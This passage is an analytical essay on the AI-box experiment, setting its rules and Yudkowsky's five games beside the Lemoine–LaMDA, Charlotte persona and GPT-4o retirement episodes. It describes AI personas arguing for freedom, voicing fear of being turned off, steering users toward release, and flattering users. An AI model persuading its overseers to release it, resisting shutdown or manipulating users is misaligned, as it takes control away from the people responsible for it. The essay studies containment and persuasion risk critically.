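# How real cases of chatbot persuasion differ from the AI-box experiment, and what each is evidence for

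## What the AI-box experiment sets up

The AI-box experiment is a text conversation between two players. One, the AI party, plays an artificial intelligence on a sealed computer. The other, the gatekeeper, plays the person who can let it out, and has resolved beforehand to refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, played the AI party in the first game in March 2002 and again that July. He promised to pay the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, ten dollars for keeping him in, and the second, David McFadzean, twenty. Both let him out.

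Chatbots have since become widely used, and some users have come to believe or do things that seemed to benefit the chatbot, or at least its persona, the character it presents in conversation. A chatbot episode is a real, unstaged case of this kind. Some people see these episodes as natural versions of the wager, because a machine persuaded a human and nobody had arranged it. Whether the comparison holds depends on the wager's exact rules, which are more specific than they appear in most retellings.

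### The dispute behind the wager

The idea of locking up a dangerous AI is older than the AI-box experiment. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported the engineer K. Eric Drexler's view that people could confine a superhumanly intelligent machine and still use its results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

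By 2002 the argument had narrowed to whether an AI could persuade its human keeper to release it. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list, presents the argument as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communication channel to the programmers, who will keep the AI inside until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would convince them to let it out. The first speaker replies that a person can always say no, whatever the AI comes up with.

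That reply is stronger than it looks, because a gatekeeper can refuse without winning the debate or even following it. Yudkowsky answered in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), that people may fail to think of an argument that would convince them even if one exists. But this only shows that the sceptic might be wrong. No transhuman AI was available to settle the question, so Yudkowsky offered to play the part himself.

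Michael Wiik, a reader of the list, asked what such a game could prove. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say to convince them, and that the point was to show them wrong. A transhuman AI is presumably at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky, so if he can persuade someone who claimed the AI could not, that person overestimated his own resistance. A loss for Yudkowsky is much weaker evidence, since a better persuader might still have succeeded. He at first played only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded, because a win against anyone else would not have refuted anything the opponent believed.

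Yudkowsky sometimes claimed more for the experiment than that. When Colin Hales objected that an AI able to argue its way out would never be in the box to begin with, Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected others to propose larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He wrote that all such plans would be moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. But one gatekeeper letting the AI out does not demonstrate that a laboratory full of gatekeepers would fail to contain it.

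### Rules that make release easier

Yudkowsky wrote his protocol after the first two games, with Russell and McFadzean, which had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He reports that he voluntarily followed the AI party's rules in both games and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules in time. The full protocol is therefore a guide to later games and only partly describes these two.

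The protocol helps the AI party most by requiring the gatekeeper to keep talking. The easiest defence against persuasion is not to listen, but a gatekeeper may not turn away from the terminal and put on classical music for two hours. He also may not arrange for the AI's destruction as soon as it argues for its freedom, because the AI party cannot lose before the time is up unless it concedes. The two hours are a minimum. Yudkowsky explained on the list that the AI may go on for as long as it can get the gatekeeper to listen, and McFadzean's game lasted about four hours.

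A gatekeeper also may not hold out by demanding things that no human player could provide. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI party can say "Here it is," and the cure is real within the game. If he wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI party also supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI, and the story of how its makers built it. Everything the gatekeeper learns about the AI therefore comes from the player who wants to get out, though the gatekeeper can still answer that he does not care.

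A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI, and he has both the authority and the physical means to do so. He may make the AI rebut "advice" from imaginary friends, but he may not consult real ones or send the AI before a simulated committee. This rule tests the sceptic's claim that nobody could persuade *him*. He could avoid that test if he were allowed to say that the decision belonged to his superiors. The rule also excludes an easier route for a real AI, which under lax security might need to persuade only a night janitor with a phone. Yudkowsky set that case aside as a different question.

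Within these limits, the AI party may use any means of persuasion, including unethical ones, because a hostile AI would not hold back on ethical grounds. But a gatekeeper who knows this rule has no reason to trust anything the AI promises. Yudkowsky adds that even a phone call outside the game, in which the AI party swears it is being honest, may be another tactic.

Both players must consent before either reveals anything beyond the outcome. Yudkowsky explained on the list that people who read a transcript would say they would not have been convinced by *that*, and so would reason themselves into thinking they were safe. Secrecy probably helps the AI party within the game, since both players can say things they would keep from an audience. The pseudonymous player Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, thought the conversation would have gone differently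 without the expectation of privacy.

### Rules that make release harder

Within the story, the AI may offer the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing the AI may not offer the person playing the gatekeeper anything real, or threaten him. Nobody disputes that bribes and hired thugs would work on some people. The only real money involved is the handicap, which the person playing the AI pays if the gatekeeper refuses to let the AI out, so the small material incentive favours refusal.

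The AI party wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. Tricking him into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Nor does it count if he accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnological device or grants a limited internet connection, though a real AI could obviously use these to escape. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's account of a later game, describes an AI that obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, continuous video from people's phones, and nanobots in the atmosphere without being released from the box. Vinge's prisoner, who escapes by giving helpful advice, would also have lost the wager.

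The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, including by arguing logically or illogically, refusing outright, or dropping out of character. He may also decide what to believe as far in advance as he likes. By default, his character knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much as the player does about the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence. The gatekeeper has the last word in any dispute about the rules, and if he gives in, he must announce it himself. Wiik had worried that the AI party might lie, starting with its promise to obey the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the AI party could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that obtaining this consent would itself be a finding.

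In theory, all this leaves the AI party with very poor odds, and Yudkowsky did not intend the contest to be fair. When Anders Sandberg suggested running the scenario as a role-playing game, Yudkowsky asked him to label it as one. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance would have been a valid result of the experiment.

It is less clear whether the game is harder or easier than guarding a real AI. Datawitch granted that a gatekeeper in the game has less to lose. But she pointed out that he has to hold out for only two hours, while a real guard would do it as a full-time job, and that his opponent has ordinary intelligence and can leave only if he agrees. She did not claim that these differences cancel out, and nobody has a way to measure whether they do.

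### Variants

Yudkowsky suggested several variations for others to try. Most of them divide the power to release the AI. The AI might have to persuade a whole committee, a majority of its members, or a single player who simulates a committee. It might also face a gatekeeper who is able to release it but not authorized to. In the most elaborate version, each committee member can release the AI alone but is authorized to do so only jointly with the rest. The AI can speak to each member in secret, and any member may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Another variant makes the AI's task easier by letting it win if the gatekeeper accepts a Trojan horse, a gift that the AI could use to escape. A third party judges whether the gatekeeper has accepted one. Yudkowsky also suggested an even bet, under which a gatekeeper who released the AI would have to pay.

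Hal Finney, another member of the list, was struck by the results but wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been and why they had wanted to keep the AI in. He proposed a public conversation before the game, in which outsiders would question the gatekeeper and press him with reasons to keep the AI in, so that a later change of mind would impress people more. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page as a recommendation.

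Later players made their own changes. Tuxedage (2013), in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, complained that the 2002 rules let a gatekeeper browse Facebook during the game or type "k" after every statement without reading it, and he banned both. Yudkowsky's rules are unclear on this point, because they require the gatekeeper to stay engaged but also allow simple refusal. Tuxedage's ban forces the gatekeeper to pay attention, which favours the AI party. Datawitch and her opponent played without a stake, because twenty dollars meant nothing to a well-paid engineer, and they did not announce the game publicly beforehand. Two reports of "an AI-box game" may therefore describe different tests.

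### What the wager tests

Yudkowsky wrote that each half of the protocol reflects a "very strong claim". The rules for the AI party reflect the spirit of his own, which is that a transhuman AI could "take over a human mind" with nothing but typed messages. The rules for the gatekeeper reflect the claim of a sceptic who has firmly decided to refuse and "can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI" would change his mind.

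Both claims can be true, since a sceptic may be right that he cannot imagine how the AI would persuade him, and the AI may still do it. A win for the AI does not fully establish Yudkowsky's claim, because a gatekeeper who types one sentence after hours of argument has changed his mind about one thing, and "take over a human mind" suggests much more. But a win does weaken the sceptic's inference from "I can't imagine it" to "it can't happen to me". In the protocol, Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left it to the reader's philosophy of science whether that is better than no evidence.

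Four features of the experiment matter for the comparison with chatbots. The gatekeeper makes a *commitment* to refuse before the conversation begins, and he knows what he is refusing. The AI party has an *aim*, to get out, and chooses its words to achieve it. A single voluntary act, the *release*, ends the game. The *number of trials* is tiny, with only five games in Yudkowsky's own series, of which he won three.

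People who cite either the wager or a chatbot episode as evidence often leave unsaid what it is evidence for. At least four claims are in play:

1. The *possibility claim*: some people can be brought by text alone to act for an AI's benefit. One user who writes to a company to plead against the retirement of his favourite chatbot, because the chatbot talked him into it, would make this true.
2. The *frequency claim*: this happens to a stated share of ordinary users. An example is the assertion that one user in ten thousand writes such a letter in a given year.
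3. The *steering claim*: an AI that aims at a particular act can choose words that bring it about. Suppose that a developer instructs a chatbot to get people to donate to one named charity, and that they then do so more often than similar people who talked to it without that instruction.
4. The *gatekeeper claim*: a person who has resolved to refuse, knows the danger and holds the decision can be talked into release. An engineer who alone can connect a confined system to the internet, who has been told that it will try to persuade her and has sworn to refuse, and who connects it after an evening's conversation, would be a case.

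If the gatekeeper claim is true, so is the possibility claim, because releasing an AI is one way of acting for its benefit. The converse does not hold, since even a thousand letter-writers would be no evidence for the gatekeeper claim if none of them had meant to resist. Testing the frequency claim requires counting both the users who acted and those who did nothing, and games against hand-picked sceptics cannot provide that count, however many are played.

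## Three chatbot episodes that resemble the experiment

In 2022 a Google engineer began advocating for a chatbot that he had volunteered to test. A few months later another engineer, who ran a small startup, planned to rebuild a chatbot persona that had argued for its freedom. In 2025 ChatGPT users protested until OpenAI brought back a model it had just withdrawn. In each episode people who had talked with a chatbot acted, or planned to act, for its benefit, though nobody let an AI out of a sealed computer.

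### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021. LaMDA was Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, and it ran on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Lemoine had signed up to check whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that when Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion, its replies turned to its own rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

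One exchange concerned Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect its own existence unless a human orders otherwise or a human would come to harm. Lemoine had always thought this amounted to building mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked him whether a butler is a slave. He answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine told Tiku that this awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole". Lemoine, who was also an ordained priest, said he had concluded as a priest, rather than as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person. He tried to prove it by experiment only after reaching that conclusion.

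In April 2022 he shared a document with Google's top executives, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). He and an unnamed collaborator had edited it together from nine conversations they held with LaMDA on 28 and 30 March. They shortened and reordered the exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, marking where they had done so. They kept LaMDA's wording but sometimes joined several replies into one.

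Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes that it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees. Later he asks what it is afraid of, and it describes a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death for me". When LaMDA's replies turn to a worry that people will use it as a tool, Lemoine reassures it that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person, and says he trusts that they will then treat it well. LaMDA asks him to promise that, and he promises to do everything he can.

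Lemoine did consider that he might be wrong. He asked LaMDA whether he was just projecting, and pointed out that it sometimes described experiences he knew it had never had, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathize. But questioning LaMDA is a poor way to find out whether it felt anything, because a model trained on human writing could give such answers either way.

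Tiku found that LaMDA's answers depended heavily on who was asking. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had thought she wanted a robot. She tried again, following his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. Lemoine had warned Google's executives that LaMDA generates personas whose properties can change from one conversation to the next. He did not know whether to ask about the sentience of the whole system or of each persona separately.

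Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the company's head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June 2022 the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it in his absence, but nobody replied.

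He then went public and published transcripts of the conversations. He also passed on what he described as LaMDA's requests. According to Leith's Spectator article, *Perhaps human consciousness ain’t all that*, these included that Google ask for LaMDA's consent before running further tests on it and acknowledge it as an employee rather than property.

Wired first reported that Lemoine had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. Lemoine corrected this in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), saying that LaMDA asked him to get an attorney, he invited one to his house, and LaMDA talked to the man and chose to retain him. Lemoine also claimed that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, which Google denied. Lemoine said the lawyer backed off after large firms threatened him and he started to worry about being disbarred.

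Lodewick neither names nor quotes the lawyer, so these details depend on Lemoine's account. LaMDA does not ask for a lawyer in the March interview, and without a transcript of the conversation in which it did, we can't tell whether Lemoine raised the idea first. Either way, he brought a lawyer to the chatbot because he believed it was entitled to representation.

Google fired Lemoine in July 2022. CNN (2022) reported that the company cited violations of its employment and data security policies and called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded". A Google spokesman had already told Tiku that such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences and can improvise on any fantastical topic. According to Fortune (2022), the outside AI researchers who argued about the case on Twitter all agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient, and disagreed only about who was partly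 to blame for Lemoine's belief. When Futurism interviewed Lemoine after the chatbot boom had begun, he still thought that some AI agents were sentient.

Lemoine's case supports the possibility claim well, since Google confirmed much of what he did and he lost his job over it. It is less clear how much LaMDA's text contributed. Tiku suggested that Lemoine may have been "predestined" to believe in LaMDA, given his religious upbringing, his ordination as a mystic Christian priest and his study of the occult. The case offers little support for the gatekeeper claim. The interview contains no request to leave Google's computers, and neither Tiku nor Lodewick reports that Lemoine tried to copy the system elsewhere.

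Some people nevertheless took Lemoine's behaviour as a lesson about how humans will treat advanced AI. Philosophy Now's *AI and Human Interaction* uses it to correct several assumptions in AI ethics, including that people will bond most strongly with robots. LaMDA had no body, and Lemoine talked to it through a chat window, much as the gatekeeper talks to the AI party. Another engineer, who had at first thought Lemoine was out of his mind, made the comparison with a boxed AI.

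### The engineer and Charlotte

In January 2023 this engineer published, under a pseudonym, an account of several days of talking to a persona called Charlotte. He had worked in technology for more than ten years and had studied AI safety for a few. He firmly believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, was the greatest existential risk facing humanity. He dismissed the chatbots of the day as "stupid autocompletes".

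He told the story in stages, beginning with his own arrogance. He found the default chatbot characters bland, but he could make a model play other characters by describing them in a prompt. On Character.AI, a service for creating such characters, he described Charlotte in one line as an AGI designed to provide the ultimate girlfriend experience. He expected crude flirtation that would soon bore him. Instead they mostly discussed philosophy, and Charlotte's replies could match his sarcasm, a quality he valued in friends. He talked for hours without a break. Charlotte was always available, whereas a human partner would eventually have grown tired or gone home, giving him time to think.

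For a time he felt he was talking to a person while still believing he was talking to an autocomplete. Charlotte occasionally asked whether he felt differently about it because it was an AI. He finally admitted that it had passed his own Turing test, meaning that it seemed to him to talk like a person even though he knew how the system worked. He justified this by arguing that Charlotte was a character running on computer hardware, just as his own personality was a character running on a brain, so either both of them existed or neither did.

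After that, he blamed nonsensical replies on clumsy machinery and regenerated them until he got a good one. This complicates his story, because he partly shaped the Charlotte he fell for by choosing among the model's replies.

Charlotte then asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and whether a sentient being had a right to independence. When he avoided the question, Charlotte returned to it. To him this felt like justified anger rather than an AI scheming to take over the world, and he felt that he was in the wrong. He finally said that he could not discuss it any more, because even if he wanted to do something, he had no access to Charlotte's source code or to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Charlotte replied that it was better to be realistic than hopeful. He managed to end the conversation and felt terrible.

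The engineer said only that he was unable to help, whereas a gatekeeper who refuses in the wager is able to release the AI. He wrote that if Charlotte had been an actual AGI, he might have been helpless to resist voluntarily letting it out of the box. He made the comparison with the AI-box experiment himself, to warn readers who thought they were immune, as he had.

He then began looking for a way around the obstacle he had just named, which supports his pessimism. The model could take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so Charlotte forgot things he had told it half an hour earlier. He wanted to work on a design that would remember everything. Since he could not get the original weights, he planned to export all their conversations and fine-tune another model on them, training it further until it behaved like Charlotte. He told Charlotte about the plan and received an ecstatic reply.

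He then thought that if he ever helped to create an AGI, he could give it Charlotte's personality and put Charlotte in charge of its capabilities. Charlotte's fondness for the man who had shaped it might stop it from destroying the world, he thought, and he briefly considered this a new approach to AI safety. A friend later pointed out that, under the fine-tuning plan, the old conversations would have taught a hostile system exactly where he was vulnerable.

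The infatuation ended because he had to restart the conversation. He used the same one-line prompt as before, but this time the model played Charlotte as an escort who had just finished a shift and had discovered a powerful way to manipulate human minds. When he asked what the manipulation was for, Charlotte answered, after some coaxing, that the goal was a new world order of AI supremacy. He understood that the model was borrowing from popular stories about evil machines, but the coldness of the reply still brought him to his senses.

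He then told Charlotte that it was not an AGI, and demonstrated this by asking it to factor a four-digit number, which it could not do. When they discussed what had happened to him, Charlotte said that people often fall in love with the idea of a perfect AI partner rather than the reality, and that such attachments usually end badly. This persuaded him to stop, though he later talked to Charlotte again to show a doubtful reader what it was like. An AI party trying to win the AI-box experiment would be very unlikely to talk the gatekeeper out of an attachment to it.

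The account is one man's report about himself, and he gave some reasons for caution. He was depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship, though he warned readers against taking comfort from that. One reader objected that he had talked to Charlotte as if he were courting a person, and had changed the subject whenever a reply seemed slightly off. Another thought the engineer had willingly deceived himself to have a certain kind of experience, and the engineer agreed that this captured what he had struggled to put into words. He knew the dangers of AI about as well as a gatekeeper is expected to under the wager's rules, but he had talked to Charlotte for enjoyment.

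### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The third episode involved far more people. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the default for most ChatGPT users until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, looked at reactions on Reddit the next day and found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint.

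OpenAI gave way within days and restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that the company would watch how many people used the model in deciding when to retire it. OpenAI (2026) later said that it had restored the model because some subscribers told it that they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

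On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of its newer models, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could mean about 100,000 people.

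Some of them protested again and begged Altman to keep the model. When he appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not directly address the retirement, but he said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". Other users tried to build their own versions at home. They used OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs call its models, and trained their copies on the original GPT-4o.

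The #keep4o movement also ran a formal campaign. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". The Chinese version, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), demands that OpenAI restore access to the old models in ChatGPT, publish their text weights and issue a signed public apology. Publishing the weights would come closest to releasing an AI from its box, because anyone with powerful enough hardware could then run GPT-4o and OpenAI could never again withdraw it.

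The users' second protest failed, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom chatbots they had set up. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model would remain available through the API, so OpenAI had not switched it off altogether.

Some commentators on AI risk describe OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 as a real case of a model resisting shutdown, with its users acting on its behalf. Others reply that OpenAI had made a flattering model and that people who liked it complained when it disappeared, which could happen without GPT-4o trying to survive.

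Even the users' motives are open to dispute. Critics had accused one version of GPT-4o of sycophancy, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them even when that meant saying something untrue, so flattery may explain some of the attachment. One user wrote on X that only GPT-4o had made declarations of love feel real. But other users may simply have lost a useful tool, and customers also complain when companies discontinue products that cannot talk. The protest alone does not show how many of the protesters would have stayed silent if GPT-4o had been equally useful but less charming.

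The persuasion was also less direct than in the wager. OpenAI was in the gatekeeper's position because it held the decision, but it was responding to pressure from users who had talked with GPT-4o. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the model persuaded any of the decision-makers itself. The episode is therefore some evidence for the possibility claim, to the extent that GPT-4o's conversation won the protesters over, but almost no evidence that a chatbot can persuade a person who has resolved to refuse it.

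### The cases beside the wager

The table compares the three episodes with the four key parts of the AI-box experiment. "Partial" means something similar occurred, but without a feature the wager requires. The last row shows whether anyone can count the attempts, as Yudkowsky could count his five games.

| Part of the wager | Lemoine and LaMDA | The engineer and Charlotte | Users and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
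| A commitment to refuse, made beforehand | Absent: he was testing for hateful language | Partial: he knew the danger, but had not resolved to resist Charlotte | Absent: the users had made no resolution to resist |
| An AI that aims to get out | Partial: the persona expressed wishes, but the interview contains no request to leave | Partial: the persona argued for freedom, then helped to end the attachment | Absent: nobody has shown that the model sought its own return |
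| A single voluntary act of release | Absent: he took several steps for LaMDA, none of which freed it | Absent: he lacked the weights and did not carry out his plan | Partial: OpenAI restored the model by one decision, but later retired it from ChatGPT |
| A small, known number of trials | Absent: one reported case among an unknown number of conversations | Absent: one volunteered account from a public service | Absent: a protest that emerged from a very large body of users |

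## The gatekeeper's commitment to refuse

None of the people in the three chatbot episodes had decided beforehand to refuse the chatbot anything. This does not matter for the possibility claim, which is about people in general. It even makes the episodes better evidence for the frequency claim, since ordinary users rarely start a chat determined to refuse. But it leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the gatekeeper claim. The size of that gap depends on how much commitment adds to a person's resistance. The wagers are the obvious place to look for an answer, because their gatekeepers were supposed to be committed, though some were much more committed than others.

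### What commitment consists of

A person who guards an AI can be committed to refusing in at least four ways. He may have resolved to refuse before the conversation starts, he may believe that letting the AI out would be dangerous, he may owe it to other people to keep the AI in, and he may have something of his own to lose if he doesn't. A person can have some of these commitments without the others. For example, a night guard who thinks the danger is nonsense still has a duty and a salary. A scientist may believe in the danger without having decided what she will do when the AI starts to plead.

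Hal Finney doubted the first two gatekeepers' resolve and also asked what repercussions they had imagined if they changed their minds. The rules don't settle this, because a gatekeeper may resolve whatever he likes, but nobody checks that he has done so. The rest of his commitment, including any repercussions for changing his mind, exists mostly in the story.

This is clearest with the belief in danger. A player may be certain that a real superhuman AI would destroy the world, but he also knows that he is typing to another human. *about the ai box experiment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Yudkowsky's game establishes only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. This goes a little too far, because a player who has sworn not to post that message and then posts it has still abandoned a resolve, though he did not believe that posting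 it was dangerous.

In the game, worrying about AI may even give the gatekeeper a reason to release it. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* lists an argument that the AI party could try on such a gatekeeper: if the AI wins, more people will take an interest in making AI safe. The argument still works if the gatekeeper drops out of character, but only on someone who already thinks the subject is important. A real guard with the same worry would have good reason to refuse. Yudkowsky wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he had neither bribed the other player nor otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether he used this argument or would have counted it as a violation.

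The rules deliberately leave out the duty, so a gatekeeper who gives in betrays no superior, as a real guard would. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion of the wager that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, another member, Arenamontanus, passed on a colleague's counterexample. Real prisoners presumably argue for their release a good deal, and very few get out that way. Arenamontanus attributed this to the system around the jailer, which can punish disloyalty and check decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wanted to help a prisoner would still have to get him past another guard at the front door, which makes the first guard less likely to try. Arenamontanus did not know whether such a system would hold a superhuman AI, but the lone gatekeeper in the wager lacks this support, which most real guards have.

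The gatekeeper's resolve to refuse can be conditional or unconditional. The man in Yudkowsky's opening dialogue wants to keep the AI sealed up until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. If the AI convinces them, they can release it without breaking their resolution. Someone who resolves to refuse *whatever he comes to think* must keep refusing even if he sincerely believes the AI is harmless, which a conscientious person may find hard to do for two hours, let alone for years.

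One later gatekeeper, Alexei, had announced that saying no was not that hard. While preparing for his game, he noticed that he might feel compelled to release the AI if, in the AI party's backstory, its makers had been impossibly careful about safety. He asked for a rule change so that he, not the AI party, would decide the facts of the imagined world. Tuxedage's simpler advice to gatekeepers is to precommit to keeping the AI in the box regardless of what happens in the game, and to remember that they can use illogic to their advantage.

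### Exits that chatbot users have

Chatbot users usually have none of the four parts of commitment, but they can close the window, ask a friend, or wait a week before doing anything. The wager takes these protections away from the gatekeeper.

Chatbot users are free to leave, which makes these cases stronger evidence in one way and weaker in another. If a user keeps talking for days and then acts for the chatbot's benefit, only the conversation kept him there. In that respect his yielding is more impressive than that of a gatekeeper who had to stay at the keyboard. But people who find the chatbot tiresome, or feel that it is pushing them, close the window and never appear in the reported cases, whereas the experiment requires suspicious gatekeepers to stay along with trusting ones. The real cases are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can hold a willing person, but poor evidence about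 someone who would rather leave.

Friends can sometimes protect users. A friend of the engineer who fell for Charlotte, for example, saw a danger in the engineer's plan that he had missed. Lemoine, however, kept his belief about LaMDA even after well-informed managers at Google told him it was wrong. A gatekeeper's change of mind isn't tested this way before the release, because the gatekeeper may not talk to friends during the game, so the release might have depended on that isolation. On this point, Lemoine's case is stronger evidence of persuasion.

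Waiting a week is harder to judge, because the game skips any such pause. One gatekeeper's later thoughts suggest what a real week might have done. After SoundLogic let Tuxedage out in 2013, readers asked whether the decision still seemed right. SoundLogic was not completely sure at first, and expected to know better in a week or so. "After a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic decided that it had not been the right decision. SoundLogic compared the release to a phase that the AI party had induced, rather than a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while.

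A temporary change of mind is enough for an AI that needs only one irreversible act. The users who pleaded for GPT-4o in early 2026, half a year after the first protest, had stayed attached to it for far longer than a gatekeeper's change of mind needs to last. But over those months they had also talked with it for many more hours than Yudkowsky ever had with an opponent. More time gives a person a chance to recover, but it also gives the chatbot more chances to persuade them, and neither the real cases nor the AI-box games separate these effects.

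### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI party in all five of his games. In the first two, he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum for refusing, but in the last three, the gatekeeper would pay him a much larger sum for giving in.

| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nathan Russell | $10 from Yudkowsky if the gatekeeper refused | AI released |
| 2 | David McFadzean | $20 from Yudkowsky if the gatekeeper refused | AI released |
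| 3 | Carl Shulman | A large sum from the gatekeeper if he gave in | AI released |
| 4 | Russell Wallace | A large sum from the gatekeeper if he gave in | AI kept in |
| 5 | D. Alex | A large sum from the gatekeeper if he gave in | AI kept in |

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky gives $5,000 as an example of what people offered him. He accepted only after making sure the players could afford to lose the money. He stopped after the two defeats because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

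Shulman, who works on the risks of advanced AI, later explained why he thought money could still strengthen a gatekeeper's resistance despite his loss in the third game. He had gone into the game with "an intention of being indifferent to the stakes", and played because he was interested in seeing Yudkowsky's methods. He suspected that Wallace and Alex had been less indifferent. He thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game for winning, whether money or status, and that Yudkowsky had become overconfident after beating him.

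If Shulman is right, the three gatekeepers who released the AI had little to lose or did not mind losing it, while the two who refused, Wallace and Alex, did mind. Yudkowsky won three games out of five, so there are (5 × 4) / 2 = 10 ways to choose the two he lost. If the stakes made no difference and each of these was equally likely, both losses would fall on Wallace and Alex one time in ten.

One in ten is not very small, and even that figure overstates the evidence for the hypothesis. Shulman grouped the games after he knew all the results, and he relied on his memory of his own state of mind to put himself among the indifferent players. If we sort the games by money alone, which needs no memory, Yudkowsky won both of the small-stakes games and one of the three large ones. Three of the ten ways to arrange three wins give him both small-stakes games, so chance would produce this pattern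 three times in ten. Any stronger evidence for the hypothesis comes from Shulman's testimony about himself and his guess about two other men.

Other groupings fit the results just as well. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* sorts the same five players by their closeness to Yudkowsky, with his "acolytes" letting him out and outsiders keeping him in. The article gives no evidence for this sorting, but if it is correct, it matches the results perfectly, and the probability of such a match by chance is again one in ten. The order of the games matches equally well, since Yudkowsky won the first three and lost the last two. Later opponents might have been warier, or Yudkowsky more careless. These explanations all divide the five results in the same way, so we can't use the results to choose between them.

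Yudkowsky at first insisted on opponents who could not imagine being persuaded. The people who offered him thousands of dollars for later games, he wrote, did not seem sincerely convinced that they couldn't be persuaded and were "just curious". The gatekeepers' conviction and the stakes changed together, so comparing the early and later games cannot isolate the effect of either. A gatekeeper who is curious about what the AI party will try also has some reason to go along with it.

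People have disagreed about whether playing for money makes the game more realistic. One of Shulman's readers complained that Shulman had not taken the game seriously, because the gatekeeper he was playing would have had a great deal to lose. Another thought games without money were the most realistic, provided the gatekeeper can pretend properly, because a bet gives him a reason to refuse even if he becomes convinced that release would be best for the imagined world. Shulman agreed that a real guard would face far higher stakes than a player, but pointed out that these would include real reasons to release the AI as well as real reasons not to. A $5,000 stake imitates the guard's fear of a bad outcome, but the game has no equivalent of an AI that could actually cure the guard's sick child.

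After losing, Shulman still supported confining AI systems where it makes sense, and thought the game provided only "a bit of evidence". The wiki article quotes Wallace, who did not release the AI, as saying that he seriously considered throughout whether to do so, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it." So a gatekeeper can evidently take the arguments seriously and still refuse, as the sceptics in the original dispute had said they could.

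### Games by other players

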